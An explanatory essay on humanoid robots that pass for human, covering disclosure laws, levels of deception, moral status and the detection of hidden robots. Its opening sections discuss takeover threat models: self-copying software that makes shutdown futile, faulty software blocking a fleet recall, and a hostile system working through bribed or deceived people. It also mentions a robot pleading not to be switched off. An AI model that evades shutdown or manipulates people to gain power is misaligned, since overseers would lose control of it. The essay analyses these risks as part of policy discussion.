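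A robot can't multiply the way a program can, because each new body has to be built in a factory. But Bostrom points out that software agents that can switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves need not care much about preserving any particular body. Such a robot would have less reason to resist being switched off, but switching it off would also achieve less, because any copy on a server would be unaffected. Robots running identical software would also share its faults, so a bad update would affect all of them on the same night.

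A maker can use the same connection to recall a whole fleet at once, but only if the robots are online and the faulty software can't block the command. If a robot has to balance, the command must first bring it safely to the floor. If the command fails, somebody has to fetch the robots. Warehouse staff can find mechanical-looking robots by sight, but robots that pass for human could be anywhere that people are, so finding them would depend on records or tracking devices.

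A single disobedient robot looks easier to contain than a disobedient program because it is in one place and needs to be recharged. Robots become harder to contain as they grow more numerous and start to do the charging, repairs and guarding themselves.

### Do robots matter to the largest risks?

The danger probably starts before machines have bodies, because software can cause a catastrophe by acting through people. It can pay them, persuade them or forge an instruction from their manager, and a contractor who receives the money may never ask who sent it.

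A machine that works through people, though, still depends on them. People run the power stations, mine the metals and replace the failed drives in data centres. A system that disabled humanity would soon lose its electricity, so even a machine with hostile goals would have a reason to keep people alive and working. Robots that could do all of that work would remove that reason. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* questions whether a machine would have hostile goals in the first place. The robots would not give it such goals, but they would make them much easier to carry out.

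The same dependence restrains people who own machines. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will shoot, and a company that wants to hide a crime needs employees who will keep quiet. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If ten such people with a robot force could do the same job, that chance would be about 90 per cent. The real figures would be less extreme, because soldiers influence one another and have often obeyed terrible orders. But governments have also fallen when troops refused to shoot.

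Robots could therefore concentrate political power as well as wealth, and better control of robots would not prevent that. A robot guard that always defers to its owner would pass every test in the off-switch game, which tests only whether the robot serves the person holding the switch. A perfectly obedient robot army is safer than a disobedient one if its owner is decent, but may be more dangerous if he isn't. Protection would have to come from limits on the owner, such as a requirement that several independent people approve an order, or laws about who may own armed robots.

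This risk comes from autonomy, and human likeness adds very little to it because a robot soldier does not need to look human. Steering 1,000 robots from a distance may take 1,000 operators, any of whom can refuse, but a few people can command 1,000 robots that choose their own steps. A human appearance would help mainly with infiltration or with hiding how many robots somebody had.

### The sceptics' case

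Sceptics can fairly say that today's robots are a long way from this. Even if all 82,000 humanoids projected for 2026 ship, that is about one for every 100,000 people. They depend on chargers and technicians, and they struggle to handle a wet glass, so they are not going to maintain a power station.

Fleet size is the weakest of these points because it can change quickly. If shipments doubled every year from 82,000, they would reach about 84 million a year by 2036. That growth isn't guaranteed, and because robots need factories, metals and buyers, people would have years to notice it. Short battery life is a more lasting limit, but an owner can work around it with spare batteries or by running robots in shifts.

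Robots' poor dexterity is a good reason to doubt that machines could soon manage without people, because running an economy takes millions of awkward manual jobs, many of them in cramped spaces that differ from one building to the next. A ruler could still soon need fewer soldiers, since guarding a gate or blocking a street takes far less skill, and the robots for it don't need two legs or fingers.

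The narrow goals of most robots are probably the best protection against losing control of them at the moment. If a robot has to bring a glass of water, switching it off can interrupt the task for only a few minutes, until the glass is on the table. With a standing job such as "keep the residents safe tonight", switching the robot off at any time before morning interrupts the work, and the robot could always find one more thing to check. Owners can keep some of the protection by giving robots short tasks that expire, but a care home that is short of staff will still be tempted to hand over the whole night shift.

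## Should robots have to be recognisable as machines?

Governments can already regulate whether a robot looks like a machine, because its maker chooses its appearance, whereas nobody yet knows how to guarantee which goals it will pursue. Proposals range from requiring robots to answer honestly when asked what they are to a ban on building robots that pass for human.

### Four rules, from mildest to strictest

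A rule requiring disclosure on request places almost no burden on an honest owner, and it helps a letting agent who already has doubts. But people seldom ask. Most of those who met the echoborg without being warned put her odd conversation down to acting or shyness, so they probably would not have thought to ask.

A stricter rule would make robots identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed this for autonomous systems in 2016 as part of a "Turing Red Flag" law, named after an 1865 British law that required someone to carry a red flag ahead of a road locomotive. His proposal would also require designers to make these systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else. The woman on the ladder would hear the announcement as soon as she called down to the android, but a father who looks across a playground and mistakes an android for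 a man sitting beside his daughter would not.

The father needs a robot that looks like a machine from where he is standing. In 2010, experts convened by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) drew up five principles of robotics. One was that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. The principle does not specify whether a label would be enough. Paterson, Maker and colleagues (2022), in *The AI pretenders*, doubt that fine print has much effect when everything else about a robot is lifelike, and suggest that a clunkier design might remind people that they are dealing with a machine.

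Visible design also works for people who don't speak the robot's language or who arrive after the announcement. But clothing would hide a metal chest, so the signs would have to be on the face and hands, and in the voice for people who can't see them.

The strictest rule is a complete ban on robots that pass for human, including in workshops and private homes. A narrower design rule could apply only in public places or make exceptions for theatres. The American law professor Frank Pasquale argued in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) that robots and AI should not counterfeit humanity. Some supporters of a complete ban add that people should know from the first moment of a physical encounter that they are dealing with a robot, without having to ask or look for a mark on its neck.

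Any ban on robots that pass for human must define passing, because a robot may fool a hurried commuter but not a flatmate. A regulator could show judges brief glimpses of the robot among real people, and require that they judge the real people to be human at least, say, 90 percentage points more often than the robot. The judges should include children and people with poor eyesight, since they most need the rule and may not recognise a robot that a roboticist would.

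### The argument from counterfeit money

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known argument for strict rules in *The Atlantic* in 2023. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the main passages. Dennett was writing about fake people on screens, and compared them to counterfeit money, which governments have long punished harshly because it undermines trust. He called these fakes "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted the law to forbid creating them or passing them along.

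On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the argument. Slightly condensed, it runs like this:

1. People instinctively treat anything that behaves like a person as a person.
2. Once fakes are common, nobody can take it for granted that a stranger is real, so people trust one another less.
3. Powerful companies control the fakes and can use them to manipulate people.
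4. People who can no longer tell what is real may give up trying and become passive.
5. Democracy depends on informed and active citizens.
6. So counterfeit people threaten democracy and freedom.
7. The law should forbid anything that threatens these, and severely punish whoever creates it.

The echoborg studies suggest that the first step is sound. Some critics nevertheless accused Dennett of hypocrisy for taking it. He had argued for decades that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does, and on that view a convincing fake might have real beliefs. Danaher rejects this criticism, partly because having beliefs is not enough to make something a person. He adds that an army of artificial people under one company's control would be worrying even if they were persons.

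The loss of trust in step 2 depends on how common the fakes are and whether people have another way to check. The philosopher Schliesser (2023) replied in *Counterfeit digital persons* that much of life still happens face to face, including weddings and votes in parliament. A reader commenting on his essay gave the example of online dating, where a fake person can arrange to meet but can't turn up.

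People who doubt that someone on a screen is human can ask to meet in person, but a robot that passes for human would defeat that check. Dennett's argument would therefore be stronger for these robots than it was for chatbots. The robots would also be far more expensive. At Moya's planned price of about $173,000, ten thousand of them would cost $1.7 billion, while ten thousand fake accounts cost very little.

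Step 3 is a good argument for controlling persuasive AI, but a weaker one for controlling human likeness. Software already argues more persuasively than people do, even when it isn't presented as human, and people seem to trust a machine about as much as a person who performs equally well. Danaher similarly says at the end of his reply that the threat to freedom doesn't come mainly from AI's person-like features.

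Dennett gives little evidence for step 4. People have lived with fraud for a long time, and Schliesser points out that they responded with passwords, identity cards and passport controls rather than giving up. He also disputes step 5, because voters in large democracies have never been well informed, and parties, the press and civil servants partly make up for what voters don't know. Fakes can still do harm by deceiving voters who knew little to begin with.

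The comparison with money also has problems, because the old death penalties for counterfeiting are poor evidence of how much harm fake coins did to anyone but the ruler. Another reader of Schliesser's essay, Tim Worstall, distinguished coins made of cheap metal, which destroyed confidence, from good coins struck without the king's permission, which cost the king revenue. Rulers punished both. Schliesser argues that counterfeiting mainly hurt the ruler, and that fake coins sometimes helped trade when real ones were scarce.

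Danaher builds on this to question the motives behind the alarm. Some early studies found that generative AI helped less skilled workers most, so highly educated people may fear losing an advantage. That may be true of some of them, but their arguments could still be sound. Danaher accepts that Dennett's worries about manipulation remain.

There is still a case for a narrower law than Dennett's language suggests. Toy money is legal because no shop would mistake it for real money. By the same reasoning, the law should stop people from passing robots off as humans, but it can allow robots whose friendly faces are obviously artificial.

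### What the law already requires

Robot safety standards don't cover whether a robot looks like a person, so the existing rules on this come from AI laws, most of which legislators wrote with chatbots in mind.

The European Union has the broadest disclosure rule. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people are told they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A grace period until December, described in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, covers only the marking of AI-generated content by systems that were already on the market.

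The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots among the systems covered. Under the guidelines, a system must answer truthfully when asked whether it is an AI, and its disclosure cannot rely on a hidden watermark or a line in the terms and conditions. Telling people once will usually be enough, but companions and systems that deal with vulnerable people will probably need to repeat the disclosure.

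A company need not tell people they are dealing with a machine if that is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly and applies it only where there is "almost no doubt". Visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that a robot is a machine, while close imitation of a human makes it less obvious, so the law gives designers a mild reason to leave some metal showing. But the exception doesn't apply where the people likely to encounter the robot include those who would find this less obvious, such as small children, so even a robot with a metal head might have to identify itself as a machine in a railway station.

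Article 50 leaves several gaps for a robot that passes:

- The duty depends on a two-way exchange. An android that walks through a crowd without responding to anyone doesn't seem to owe the crowd an announcement, even if it records every face (though data protection law would still apply).
- The duty to announce falls on the provider. If a private owner silences the announcement, it is unclear that he breaks this particular rule.
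- The separate rule on deepfakes covers images, audio and video. A silicone copy of somebody's brother is none of these, although its synthetic voice might be covered.
- The police may use undisclosed AI to investigate crimes where a law authorises it, and the Commission's examples include undercover agents.

China's rules on human-like interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, in text, video or other formats. That seems broad enough to include robots. Providers must tell users that they are not dealing with a real person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, providers must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, showing how long the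 user has been talking. They must also end the service promptly when a user asks to leave. A companion robot that begged its owner not to switch it off, as the NAO robot did in Horstmann's experiment, would probably break that last rule.

The Chinese measures exclude customer service, so they probably wouldn't cover an android receptionist. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), less than a fifth of the price of one Moya, but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes China's recent rules as layers, covering first conversation, then virtual avatars, then physical robots. It says the new standards for humanoids deal with physical safety and responsibility.

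A 2018 California law forbids people to use a bot online to mislead somebody about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, but it doesn't cover a robot at someone's door. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a clear notice whenever a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the law excludes customer service bots and stand-alone devices that don't sustain relationships or elicit emotional responses. The exclusion for devices would be unnecessary if no device could count as a companion chatbot, so the law probably covers a companion android.

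The table applies these laws to three androids that pass for human. The answers are interpretations of the rules as written, and a court might disagree with some.

| Law | Android receptionist | Android companion | Android that walks through a crowd in silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Must disclose | Must disclose, probably with reminders | Probably no duty |
| China's 2026 measures | Probably excluded as customer service | Probably must disclose | No duty |
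| California's bot law | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Excluded as customer service | Probably must disclose | No duty |

None of these laws requires a robot to look like a machine. They allow a company to sell a robot that is indistinguishable from a human, as long as it tells people it is a machine.

### Degrees of pretending

A robot may introduce itself as a machine and then go on to talk about its hopes and feelings. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, sort machines into levels by what their design invites people to believe about their human likeness, agency (acting on their own goals) and selfhood (a lasting identity with feelings). Each level adds to the one before.

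| Level | What the design suggests | Example | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1 | Human likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | A service robot with a human appearance that says it is just a robot | Most uses |
| 2 | Human likeness and agency | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Where it helps people to learn or stay healthy |
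| 3 | Human likeness, agency and selfhood | A companion that says it will miss its user | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

A robot's level depends heavily on what it is scripted to say. A vacuum cleaner at Level 0 moves to Level 3 if it announces "I love to vacuum!", then drops to Level 1 if it explains that it is a robot and can't really love anything. A robot that looks human can't get below Level 1, whatever it says.

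A robot's script can also change how much it influences people. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a NAO robot tried to influence people's guesses of how many jelly beans were in a jar. The robot persuaded them more when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system. A company that wants persuasive robots therefore has a reason to move up the levels.

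The framework is a preliminary draft, and nobody has yet tested whether designers can apply it consistently. It also doesn't easily accommodate a robot that passes for human. People who use a Level 3 companion generally know that it is a machine, though they may be wrong about whether it has feelings. An android that talks only about the weather, and never claims to have feelings, might count as Level 2, even though its neighbours make the more basic mistake of thinking it is human.

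Babel and colleagues want explicit consent at every level, obtained through a conversation about the robot's aims, methods and risks rather than a clause in a user agreement. A robot that passes for human can't have that conversation without revealing that it is a machine. By this standard, such a robot would be unacceptable at any level unless the people it dealt with had agreed beforehand to be deceived.

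### What if the robot has feelings?

Babel and colleagues treat a current machine's claim to have feelings as false. If a future robot did have feelings, a rule requiring it to deny them would make it mislead people.

In 2025, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed a principle that covers both mistakes. It holds that designers should make artificial beings that prompt emotional reactions suited to their moral status, meaning how much their interests count morally for their own sake. Under this principle, designers should not give a machine that can't suffer a face that makes its owner feel guilty about switching it off, or make one that can suffer look like a toaster, because people would mistreat it without realising.

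The principle is easy to apply to the NAO that pleaded for its life, since a hidden experimenter was controlling it. It is much harder to apply when experts disagree about whether a robot feels anything, as they may well do if robots become more sophisticated. Designers would then have to decide how the robot looks before the disagreement is settled.

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), Danaher argues that if a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being we agree has moral status, we should give the robot the same status, whatever it is made of and whoever built it. His reason is that we can't observe anyone else's feelings directly, so we rely on behaviour when we credit other people and animals with moral status.

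One objection to Danaher's view is that robots learn from recordings of people. A robot may cry out because its training data contained cries, and would do so whether or not it felt anything. By contrast, a dog's yelp is decent evidence of pain because the dog didn't learn it by copying humans. Danaher can answer that nobody has better evidence than behaviour, as Harnad also argued, and that ignoring a being that suffers could be a terrible mistake. But even on his view, seeming human for ten minutes at a reception desk would prove very little. The robot would have to behave like a person across a wide range of situations, which is closer to Harnad's Total Turing Test than to passing for human on the street.

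If Danaher is right, a thoroughly convincing android has a claim to moral consideration, and a law forbidding such androids starts to look like a law about who may exist. That is uncomfortable, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to build them. It may even be a reason to wait, because anyone who bought one would then own a being whose interests matter morally.

A duty to disclose is easier to defend, because "I am a machine" is true whether or not the machine has feelings. The European rule requires that people be told they are dealing with something artificial, and it leaves open whether that thing has feelings. Regulators would do well to leave that question open too, rather than adopt a stock phrase such as "I am just a robot and cannot feel".

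### Finding robots that break the rules

A ban on robots that pass for human deters honest companies, but swindlers will ignore it. One response would be to scan for hidden robots. Suppose that one in every 10,000 human-looking figures in a city is a robot, and that a scanner correctly identifies 99 per cent of robots and 99 per cent of people. Among a million figures, it would detect 99 of the 100 robots, but it would also mistake 9,999 of the 999,900 people for robots.

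robots flagged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

people flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of those flagged who are robots = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1 per cent

About 99 out of every 100 alarms would wrongly flag a human as a robot, because people outnumber robots so heavily. For even half the alarms to be genuine, the scanner would have to identify people correctly about 99.99 per cent of the time.

Scanning again helps a great deal if each scan makes its mistakes independently:

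| Scans failed in a row | Robots still flagged | People still flagged | Share who are robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 99% |

In practice the mistakes won't be independent. If the scanner detects metal, somebody with two artificial hips will fail all three scans, and fail them again at the next building. If it detects body heat, it could miss Moya, whose warm skin is already designed to match a person's. An X-ray would distinguish robots from people in nearly every case, but shopkeepers can't X-ray their customers.

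Scanners make more sense when someone already has good grounds for suspicion. If other evidence suggests an even chance that a particular tenant is an android, a positive result from the same scanner raises it to 99 per cent. This is a reason to use scanners in investigations rather than at every door. Limiting their use is also consistent with Schliesser's warning that fear of deception could lead governments to overreact and build a surveillance society.

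Built-in marks make robots easy to recognise without testing everyone. Dennett's model was the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that many photocopiers are programmed to detect so that they don't copy the notes. Similarly, a robot could carry a radio beacon that any phone can detect. If 95 of the city's 100 robots had working beacons, phones would detect those 95 and wrongly flag almost nobody, because people don't normally carry robot beacons.

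The other five robots would go unnoticed. If the phone detects nothing, the chance that a given stranger is a robot falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000. That is reassuring for most purposes, but less so for a rich widow with a new friend, because anyone using a robot to cheat her would have removed its beacon first. People may also trust an unmarked stranger more than they did before beacons existed. Dennett wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled such marks, but these would work only if the police could find the offenders.

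Registration would help to find them. Makers could give each robot a serial number and record its owner, as governments do with cars. Pasquale similarly argued that robots should always indicate who made, controls and owns them. The European Commission wants AI agents to disclose whom they act for, and suggests that digital identity wallets could verify this. A register would also let a family check that nobody had swapped their household robot for an identical one.

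A register would help people find out afterwards whose robot they had met, but it wouldn't help someone answering the door tell that the visitor is a machine. If a robot constantly broadcast its identity, it would also reveal where its owner went with it. Its registration number should therefore probably be readable only at close range, with the owner's name available to the police or a court.

These measures complement one another, but none is as simple as requiring robots to have a visible metal face. Under such a rule, a passer-by can recognise a lawful robot without any equipment, and an inspector can spot an unlawful one in a shop window. Neither can do much about a skilled criminal who builds robots in a workshop, but the criminal would need lifelike skin, quiet motors and good software, and the companies that sell these could keep records of their customers.

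### What would a ban cost?

Lifelike robots could do some good, and supporters of a ban should count what people would lose. The loss is smaller than it first appears, because a ban on passing removes only the extra benefit of being mistaken for human:

cost of a ban = benefit of a robot that passes − benefit of the best robot that people can recognise

If robots had to be recognisable as machines, one with a warm voice and an expressive but plainly artificial face would still be legal. It would keep most of the advantages of human-like features, such as making it clear where the robot is looking or giving a lonely person something to talk to. The truck drivers who responded better to a more human-sounding chatbot did so even when it had told them it was a machine.

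Most care tasks don't require anyone to mistake the robot for a human. Dementia is the hardest case. A man who calls an android by his late wife's name may be happier if it doesn't correct him, and repeated reminders that it is a machine could upset him each time as if he were hearing it for the first time. Human carers face the same dilemma, and some go along with a harmless mistake. But the European Commission singles out elderly people as likely to need reminders, and an exception for dementia would allow robots to deceive the people least able to detect abuse. A family or an independent guardian could agree to limited exceptions, but a company that sells care by the hour should not make that decision.

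**Therapy and teaching.** The autistic boy who made eye contact with a NAO was responding to a small plastic robot, so it didn't need to pass for human. Recognisable machines may even work better for people who find other humans intimidating. Babel and colleagues worry that a robot tutor or therapist could become less effective if it keeps repeating that it is only a machine. If so, fewer reminders would solve the problem without changing the robot's face. A lifelike android might be better for rehearsing a job interview or practising how to break bad news, but the trainee would know it was a machine.

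**Theatre and film.** An android can play a person on stage, as Ishiguro's Geminoid F has done in Japan, and the audience loses nothing if the programme lists it as a robot. A complete ban would still forbid the performance if the android looked human to the audience. An exception would be easy to enforce because the robot works in one building, the audience has bought tickets, and the company can lock the robot up at night. Researchers who want to test whether people can recognise androids need a similar exception, and the AI Act already excludes systems used only for scientific research.

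Suppose a woman too ill to travel wants to attend her sister's wedding through an android with her own face. Announcing that the guests were dealing with a machine would be accurate about the body but misleading about the conversation, because they would be talking to the real woman. Article 50 probably wouldn't require that announcement if she chose all the words herself, because it applies to AI systems that interact directly with people. The guests would still need to know that the body is heavy, that it may fall if the connection drops, and that its cameras may be recording.

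Her case doesn't show that the android has to pass for human. At a café in Tokyo, people with severe disabilities serve customers from home through white robots that are obviously machines, and the customers know that a person is speaking. The woman at the wedding might reasonably want more, including her own face and smile. She could have both on a body with visibly mechanical hands, and a badge could show guests that she was controlling it. The badge would have to change if software took over when she grew tired.
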